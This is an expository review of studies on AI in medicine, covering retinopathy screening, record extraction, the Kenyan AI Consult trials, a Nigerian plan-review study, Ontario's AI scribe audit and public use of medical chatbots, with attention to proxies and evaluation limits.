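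The system has screened more than 600,000 people in routine use in India. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), eye doctors graded a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. For severe disease, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded the four severe cases it underrated as moderate, so those patients still got a referral. About half of its alerts for severe disease were correct, although only 3.7% of the patients had it. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, and the team left out photographs on which the doctors could not agree. Even so, this is strong evidence that a system can be as accurate in routine use as in the laboratory.

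The system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs, whereas the doctors found 13.1% too poor to grade. It rejected about a third of the photographs from people over 60 and 15% of those from younger people. A clinic with mostly elderly patients would therefore have a much higher rejection rate than 20.9%.

### Finding facts in patient records

LLMs can read the free text of a patient's record, such as a surgeon's notes or a pathology report. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested how well LLMs find facts in these records. Experts prepared 1,664 questions and answers from the records of 183 patients who were being screened, diagnosed or treated for breast cancer. The models received the whole record, mostly in Finnish, and had to answer in their own words. All were open models that a hospital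 can run on its own computers.

The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of the questions correctly. A simple program that looked for matching words got 45.4%, so answering many of the questions required some interpretation. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell only slightly with longer records, from 96.4% on the shortest quarter to 93.8% on the longest. Models adapted to medicine or to Finnish had no consistent advantage. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

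About 2.9% of the best model's answers contained a clinically significant error, and these made up more than half of all its errors. The researchers also asked each question in a second wording. For about one answer in a hundred, one wording produced a correct reply and the other a clinically significant error. A doctor who asks only once can't tell whether the reply is the correct one.

Some questions were harder than the average scores suggest. On whether the patient had received treatment, such as chemotherapy, before surgery to remove the tumour, the systems' accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%. The answer depends on the order of events, and the relevant notes may be months apart.

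A hospital can also change a model's performance unintentionally. Large models need expensive hardware, so hospitals may compress them by storing their numbers less precisely. With 4-bit numbers, Llama-3.1-70B still got 92.1% of the answers right. With 8-bit numbers, which are more precise, it got 65.1%, and a related model fell from 94.8% to 11.2%. The more precise version should normally do better, so the problem is probably in how the compression software handled these models. A hospital that relied on the 95.3% score and installed the 8-bit version would have a much worse model with the same name.

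### Deciding what to ask for next

In the Finnish study, someone had already asked the right question and the record contained the answer, but a doctor with a new patient has to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. Hager and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2024 on 2,400 cases from a database of real hospital records. The models had to request examinations and test results instead of receiving them all at the start. *CLINICALMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that LLMs had limited reliability in complex clinical decisions. The models of that time are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

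Hou and colleagues built a larger simulation that follows each patient from admission to discharge. It uses 1,275 Chinese hospital records and 5,804 published case reports in English. One LLM acts as the doctor, and another, GPT-4o-mini, plays the patient and supplies test results on request. The table shows results for four models on the English cases. "Tests requested" is the share of the original case's examinations that the model recommended at the start. The diagnosis scores combine the share of correct diagnoses that the model found with the share of its diagnoses that were correct.

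| Model | Tests requested | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 28% | 32% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18% | 35% | 93% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 43% | 28% | 88% |
| Apollo2-7B (medical) | 73% | 30% | 65% |

All four did far better on the final diagnosis, when they had the whole case history, than on the first. Most of the stronger models requested fewer than half of the tests the real doctors had used. GPT-5-mini averaged 47% across all the tasks, and people averaged 88%.

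The scores for choosing tests need some caution because they don't penalise unnecessary tests. A model that ordered every test would score 100%, and ordering too many may be how Apollo2-7B, a small model, beat much larger ones. A model could also lose marks for choosing a different but sensible test. GPT-5-mini scores 35 points below the older GPT-4o-mini on final diagnosis, probably more because of how the two present their answers than how well they can diagnose. The English cases are also unusual, because doctors tend to publish reports on rare or surprising cases and the researchers left out patients who died.

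In *MLB*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from 2025 on Chinese medical tasks. The best model overall, Kimi-K2-Instruct, scored 87.8% on extracting information from medical records but 61.3% on tasks for patients, such as explaining a report or choosing the right hospital department. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the patient tasks were multiple-choice questions and most of the record tasks were not. But models were also much better at picking out the relevant findings than at making recommendations on the laboratory reports that Zhao and colleagues used, where both tasks involved the same cases.

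A high score for finding stated facts is fairly good evidence that a model will also find them in a similar hospital's records, if the hospital runs the same version of the model. It is much weaker evidence that the model will know which test to order. These studies mostly tested small, open or older models, so it is hard to say how much weaker the evidence is for the leading models of late 2026.

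Old records can't completely settle the question either, because they contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered at the time. If a model asks for a different test, nobody knows what it would have shown, and the simulation by Hou and colleagues returns the reply that no such examination took place. That reply is a clue that the real doctors didn't think the test was needed. A model that uses the clue is relying on the doctors' judgement, as the first Epic model did when it used their antibiotic orders.

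## When better ratings do not mean better care

Finding a disease, or a fact in a patient's record, is useful only if it helps the patient. It can take weeks or years to find out whether it does, and recovery depends on much besides the consultation, so researchers often use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Blood pressure, for example, is a proxy for the risk of a stroke. A proxy becomes misleading when a system improves it without improving the outcome.

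Studies of AI in clinics can measure the quality of notes, decisions or outcomes. Suppose a clinician sees a child with a fever. The note is good if it records the symptoms and findings and sets out a plan that fits them. The decision is good if the treatment suits the illness the child actually has, and the outcome is good if the child recovers. A clinician can write an excellent note about the wrong illness, and the child may recover anyway because most fevers pass. An LLM that comments on notes most directly affects the notes themselves, so any benefit to decisions or outcomes needs separate evidence.

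### Fewer errors on paper at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own. In January 2025 Penda gave about half of these officers a tool called AI Consult, which sends the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the officer finishes a part of it. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing the visit, but can still ignore its advice.

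*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the AI Consult tool over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After a month in which the officers got used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

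Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain that small gap, and about 60% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call.

The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In both groups, about 96% of the patients who responded felt better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic soon recover even if their treatment is imperfect, so preventing seven errors per hundred visits may change very few recoveries within eight days. The errors could still matter later. Overlooked high blood pressure, for example, may cause no trouble for years.

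Physicians who read the same note often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement makes a real difference harder to detect, so it doesn't explain why the notes written with AI Consult did better. The tool also changes the text the physicians read, which is a bigger problem. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long for officers with the tool and 490 for the others. The largest improvement, 32%, was in the record of the patient's history and examination. An alert may have led the officer to ask another question, or only to type in something the patient had already said. Either would improve the note, but the extra typing alone might not change the treatment.

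Korom and colleagues also had LLMs rate the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, a much larger benefit than the physicians found. The researchers suggest this may be due to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once someone starts optimising for it. AI Consult already pushes officers towards notes that an LLM would rate highly, so another LLM may overrate the benefit. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped analyse the results.

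Patients' behaviour can also be a poor measure of care quality. When the physicians judged all the medicines appropriate, 12.3% of patients later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% when they judged some inappropriate. Patients may leave satisfied because they got a drug they wanted, whether or not they needed it.

### A trial that counted treatment failures

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. All of an officer's patients were in the same group, a design known as cluster randomisation. If officers had switched the tool on and off between patients, they might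 have applied its earlier advice to patients meant to be seen without it.

Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in. They also rated 2,000 notes.

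The table compares the two groups using adjusted odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups. The range is a 95% confidence interval, roughly the values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating for the recorded diagnosis | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
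| Higher rating for the treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with a fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

The physicians' ratings of the notes and plans clearly improved, but the specific decisions did not clearly change. The antibiotic result comes from only 315 patients, so there could still be a considerable effect in either direction. Officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been rating some of GPT-4o's own text.

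### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI and 94 of 4,654 without it. The raw odds of failure were therefore about 8% higher with AI, yet the adjusted odds were 23% lower. This can happen when the two groups attend different clinics. In an invented example, AI cuts failures by a quarter at both of two clinics:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
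|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |
| With AI | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.88%) |

AI does better at each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients attend clinic A, where failures are common. The groups in the Kenyan trial were just as uneven. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is a fairer comparison than the raw percentages.

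The result also depends on a statistical model. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but some of that agreement comes from the model, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### What the trial leaves open

The interval from 0.55 to 1.08 runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so it includes no effect. In absolute terms, the researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore didn't establish whether AI Consult reduces treatment failure, though a large harmful effect on this measure looks unlikely.

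Rare outcomes need large trials because most patients would have been fine in either group and add little information. A standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates without and with the tool. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. The trial's planners increased the number by half, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. With that increase, detecting a drop from 2% to 1% takes about 7,000 patients in total. Detecting a drop from 2% to 1.6% takes about 52,000. The planners chose to look for a halving and aimed for 9,000 patients, which also allowed for dropouts, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

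Hospital admissions and deaths are even harder to study. Only 31 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis were admitted or died, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. They call the tool safe but warn that the trial couldn't rule out rare harms.

Treatment failure within 14 days is itself a proxy for health. A Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. Njeri credits AI Consult with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, and says the child would otherwise have gone home. If that had happened, a phone call two weeks later might well have found nothing wrong. This one case doesn't show how often the tool helps, but a 14-day measure can miss benefits of this kind.

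### Good advice that officers did not follow

Better advice can improve care only if the clinician acts on it. The trial's physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Even if every questionable alert led to an unjustified response, that would leave at least 634 cases in which the advice was sound but the officer's response was not. AI Consult would have scored well on a benchmark that measured only its advice, and the score would not have reflected these unjustified responses.

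Penda had run into a similar problem during the 2025 study. At first, officers who had the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as officers who couldn't see them. Penda then improved the software, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% in the group with the tool and stayed near 40% in the group without it. So the benefit depended on how the clinics introduced the tool as well as on the model.

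The trial took place in one private network of urban clinics that already audited its own care, so dataset shift could make the results different elsewhere. The network's standards were already good, which may have left less to improve. GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and a newer one might give better advice, but that advice would help only if officers followed it.

### Physicians who examined the same patients

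In the Kenyan studies, the physicians who rated the notes had never met the patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, added raters who had. They worked with 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. Each patient went through these steps:

1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
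2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. The physician reviewed any test results and then rated both of the health worker's plans, without being told which one came after the LLM's comments.

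Because the same health worker wrote both plans for the same patient, the difference between them isolates the effect of the comments. Neither plan affected the patient's treatment, so the study measures decisions and not outcomes. During the opening weeks, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, so the researchers used only later patients for the ratings, about 450 in most comparisons.

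In response to the comments, the health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. After 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care.

The physicians who had examined the patients saw much less improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced that share by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Missing medicines became 2.5 points less common and missing care instructions 2.2 points less common. Missing diagnoses stayed at 43%, and tests that the physicians considered unhelpful rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. There was weak evidence that the plans with the greatest potential for harm had become rarer, by about one point.

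The health workers' original plans had many faults, so there was room for improvement. But the cases were also difficult for them, and in 77% of cases they would normally have referred the patient to a physician. The LLM might do better with cases closer to their usual work.

### What a reader of notes cannot see

Abaluck and colleagues also had academic physicians from a teaching hospital read the written notes for 59 of the patients, including the on-site physician's note and all the test results, and judge the plans. The researchers chose patients whose original plan the on-site physician had rated very harmful, or whose two plans had received very different ratings, so the results don't represent all patients. But they show how the two groups of physicians judged the same plans.

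| | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the LLM's comments | 16 points fewer | 4 points fewer |
| Judged the original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Judged the revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The academic physicians clearly preferred the revised plans, while the on-site physicians had no clear preference. With only 59 patients, the on-site physicians' result for errors is imprecise, ranging from 13 points fewer to 6 points more, which overlaps with the academics' range. Chance is less likely to explain the gap in preferences.

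Someone reading notes can judge care only from what the clinician asked and wrote down. Suppose a patient with a cough has also been losing weight, but the health worker doesn't ask about weight. The note describes a cough, and the plan fits the note. An LLM can improve the plan by adding a follow-up date and a warning about side effects, and a reader will reasonably rate it higher. A physician who asks about weight may suspect tuberculosis and find both plans equally wrong.

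The LLM has the same limitation, because it works from the same note. To test the effect, the researchers generated new comments using the health worker's plan and the on-site physician's account of the symptoms. The LLM's suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further away, so missing information explains only part of the problem.

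Much of the disagreement between the two groups of physicians seemed to be about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics gave more credit for the extra treatment the LLM had recommended. They had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. We can't tell from the study which group was right.

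Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on either group's opinion, and their results were mixed. For malaria, the LLM's comments led health workers to drop 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. Dropping the positive test was the health worker's mistake, because the LLM had advised confirming malaria before treatment, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug. For anaemia, the comments led workers to add 27 tests, which found one case. That yield of about 4% compares with abnormal results in 11% of the patients screened. For urinary infections, workers added 15 tests, which also found one case. Treatment errors for the three conditions did not fall significantly.

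The tests also show that the on-site physicians are an imperfect standard. Like the health workers, they failed to order tests for most of the patients with anaemia or a urinary infection.

Health workers' satisfaction with the LLM did not indicate how it affected their plans. The LLM made 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed about a third of all suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had picked at random.

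The Nigerian results make it risky to infer better care from higher ratings of notes alone. But they don't prove that only the notes improved in Kenya. Penda's tool advised officers at several points in visits with real patients, whereas the Nigerian health workers got one set of comments on a plan that nobody would use.

### Ontario's AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The note is the product, so comparing it with what people said is the right test of accuracy. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, did this before it approved 20 vendors. It sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the notes. They knew what the conversations contained, so they could also spot omissions.

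The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) reports that nine of the 20 approved systems invented content, such as the statement "no masses found" or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

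Two recordings are too few to estimate any one product's error rate reliably. A scribe that invents something in one note out of ten would invent nothing in either recording's note 81% of the time ($0.9^2$). If all 20 systems were equally prone to invention, nine failures in 20 would correspond to roughly one note in four ($1 - \sqrt{0.55} \approx 0.26$). That figure would apply to real visits only if the recordings resembled them.

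The purchasing process gave these errors little weight. Of the 530 available points, 20 (4%) were for accurate notes and 159 (30%) were for the vendor's presence in Ontario. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A vendor needed 371 points in total but had no minimum for accuracy, so it could score zero there and still reach 510. The total was a proxy for the quality of a scribe, but much better or worse notes would have changed it very little. Doctors nevertheless heard that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions", according to Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*.

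Vendors also produced their notes offline. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. It rejected the auditor's advice to give more weight to accuracy, security and bias controls, saying the combination of mandatory and scored criteria was already appropriate.

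Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors occurred in testing, not in real use, and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). He is right that the audit doesn't document an error in a real patient's record. But buyers test a product to predict how it will perform, and Ontario approved the systems that had made these errors. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, pointed out that scribes were already in use, CHCH reported. Her own doctor used one during a recent visit, and she asked the doctor to check the transcript.

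A stronger criticism is that the tests took place in 2024. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, says the audit describes an old procurement and does not cover current use. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, makes a similar point in Glauser (2026), *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*. The audit's error counts are therefore a poor guide to how accurate scribes are in late 2026. Measuring that would require testing the current versions, preferably on far more than two conversations.

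Doctors value scribes for good reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Glauser cites a US study in which documentation time fell by 16 minutes for every 8 hours of patient care, and another in which the share of physicians with burnout fell from 52% to 39% after 30 days. Neither figure measures whether the notes are correct.

Falk and Li both stress that doctors are supposed to review every note. But the approved scribes did not have to include a step where doctors confirmed they had done so, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken the review. Review can still catch errors. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that a scribe had recorded a patient as not drinking when the patient had two alcoholic drinks a week, and that he corrected the error immediately. Omissions like the missing mental health details may be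 harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember something that isn't in the note.

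## Members of the public asking chatbots for medical advice

People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms usually have no medical training, unlike a doctor correcting an AI scribe's note, who heard the patient and knows what a sound note looks like. Chatbot users must decide which symptoms to mention and how much of the reply applies to them. Medical exams test neither step, so a chatbot's exam score predicts how well it will serve these users only if they get from it what testers get. That assumption affects many people, since about 230 million discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026).

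### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the assumption in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The three doctors agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms in each scenario.

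Between August and October 2024, researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used an LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants imagined themselves in a medical scenario, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

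Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models, which still implies a success rate below 50%.

The chatbots made no detectable difference to how often participants chose the right response. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The models alone averaged only 56.3% on this question, so accuracy had less room to drop when people used them.

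### Where the right answer got lost

| Share with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Anywhere in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second comes partly from information that participants left out. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked, but in the other nine the participant never did.

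The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave a British participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

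The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models did this in about 69% of conversations, so roughly half of those participants, or more, left the condition out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. The Nigerian health workers, despite their training, were not much better at choosing among an LLM's suggestions.

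The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, which could have made the task harder or easier than it is for real patients. Someone who is ill has more reason to read the reply carefully and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. But they may be frightened or in pain, and they don't have a doctor's description of the symptoms to work from. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may recognise on their own, so a chatbot might help more with rarer ones.

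### What cheaper tests would have predicted

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a test without human participants would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Exam scores and user success were largely uncorrelated, so the exam scores couldn't be used to predict which scenarios people would have the most trouble with.

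Simulated patients did not reproduce the human results, even though they also hold a conversation. The researchers had an LLM play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models. These simulated patients did considerably better than people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right response 57.3% of the time. They also varied far less: in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often the human participants did.

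### Chatbots that ask the questions

Newer models have replaced all three from the Oxford trial. The user studies published since the trial mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and none repeats the Oxford comparison with the strongest models of late 2026. Some of these studies tested a likely remedy, having the chatbot interview the user as a doctor would. Doctors rely heavily on such interviews. In a 1975 study, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

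*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, and the other four were designed to draw out more information before listing possible diagnoses. The researchers compared the chatbots' lists with the diagnoses that some participants later reported getting from a clinician. The four interviewing chatbots were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. Their top five suggestions included the right diagnosis in roughly three quarters of cases.

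A system also did well when it interviewed patients at a Boston clinic before their appointments. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients. However, the clinic had already screened out emergencies, and a physician watched every conversation.

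Google researchers led or took part in both studies, which measured how accurate the system's conclusions were, not what patients took from them. The results therefore suggest a remedy for missing information, but not for the loss that occurs when users choose among the system's suggestions.

Patients' own ratings may not be a reliable guide to how clinicians would judge their chatbot conversations. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimally instructed chatbot with one that led people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. In the surveys, 74% of those who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57% of the others. Clinicians also rated the structured conversations more highly. But patients' and clinicians' ratings were not significantly correlated, so the people who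 felt best prepared weren't reliably those whose conversations the clinicians thought best.

Ordinary chatbots often give advice before asking enough questions. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent vague opening messages to three current models in July 2026. One patient reported vomiting and possible food poisoning, and mentioned only later that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced that number to zero.

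Even with the instruction, the models didn't always ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, only one of the three asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. The test had only four scenarios, with one run of each, and no human users. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) describes a similar problem with GPT-6 Sol. When a simulated patient who valued privacy and time asked the model to stay focused, it did so and got much less information than it did from a more forthcoming patient.

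Chatbot advice can affect the care patients receive. In a month-long experiment at a Chinese hospital, covering more than 10,000 visits, Chen and colleagues offered randomly selected patients a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17% of those offered it used it. Even so, the share of patients who got a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had diagnostic tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%. These changes match the advice of the chatbot, which attached warnings to most mentions of medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers found no evidence of worse health in the short term but couldn't tell whether patients were better off overall.

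### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it recommended less urgent care than was needed in 51.6% of emergencies. OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse Today.

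The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each version 16 times, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The model had to choose one of four options: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. It could use only the information in the message, and had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question.

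Only four of the 60 cases were clear emergencies, and they covered two diagnoses. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health under-triaged them. Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Emergency | Symptoms only | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The 51.6% rate comes from these 33 misses in 64 responses, and 28 of the misses concern asthma. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies, the system missed none. Including them would lower the rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the system misses real emergencies, because the researchers didn't choose the cases to match how often each condition occurs.

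The reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six models on all 60 cases in four formats. Under-triage on the four emergency cases varied widely with the format, but accuracy across all 60 cases stayed between 79% and 84%. An earlier version of the reply claimed that natural conversation improved the models' performance. The current version drops that claim because the models did slightly worse with patient-style messages and free-text answers than with the original format.

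The format had a much larger effect on an asthma case that the researchers created themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could reply freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Multiple choice raises scores on medical exams, but it can also make a model look worse than its written advice.

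The reply also objects that the original test's symptoms-only cases left out the test results but kept the same urgency rating. A patient with known type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading, but the model wasn't allowed to ask for it. The original scale also had no option for care later the same day, so a model that would otherwise have recommended it had to choose between the emergency department and a wait of at least 24 hours.

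These are good reasons not to treat 51.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But the reply didn't test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't show that the product is safe. Each format also produced new answers, so a difference between two formats could come from the advice or from how the judges scored it. The one physician who reviewed a sample of answers for the reply disagreed with the three who set the original ratings, and did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

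Another of the original findings is harder to attribute to the answer format. A 27-year-old patient said they had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal test results. Both versions of the message used the same multiple-choice format.

The two sides also disagree about what would happen with real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results, because people leave out symptoms. The reply points out that people can answer follow-up questions. The Oxford transcripts support both points, since more than half of the first messages were incomplete and some participants added information later.

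*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions and found lower rates of under-triage. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern with a similar four-level scale. In March and April 2026, the researchers tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 psychiatric cases written by an LLM and checked by a psychiatrist. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours.

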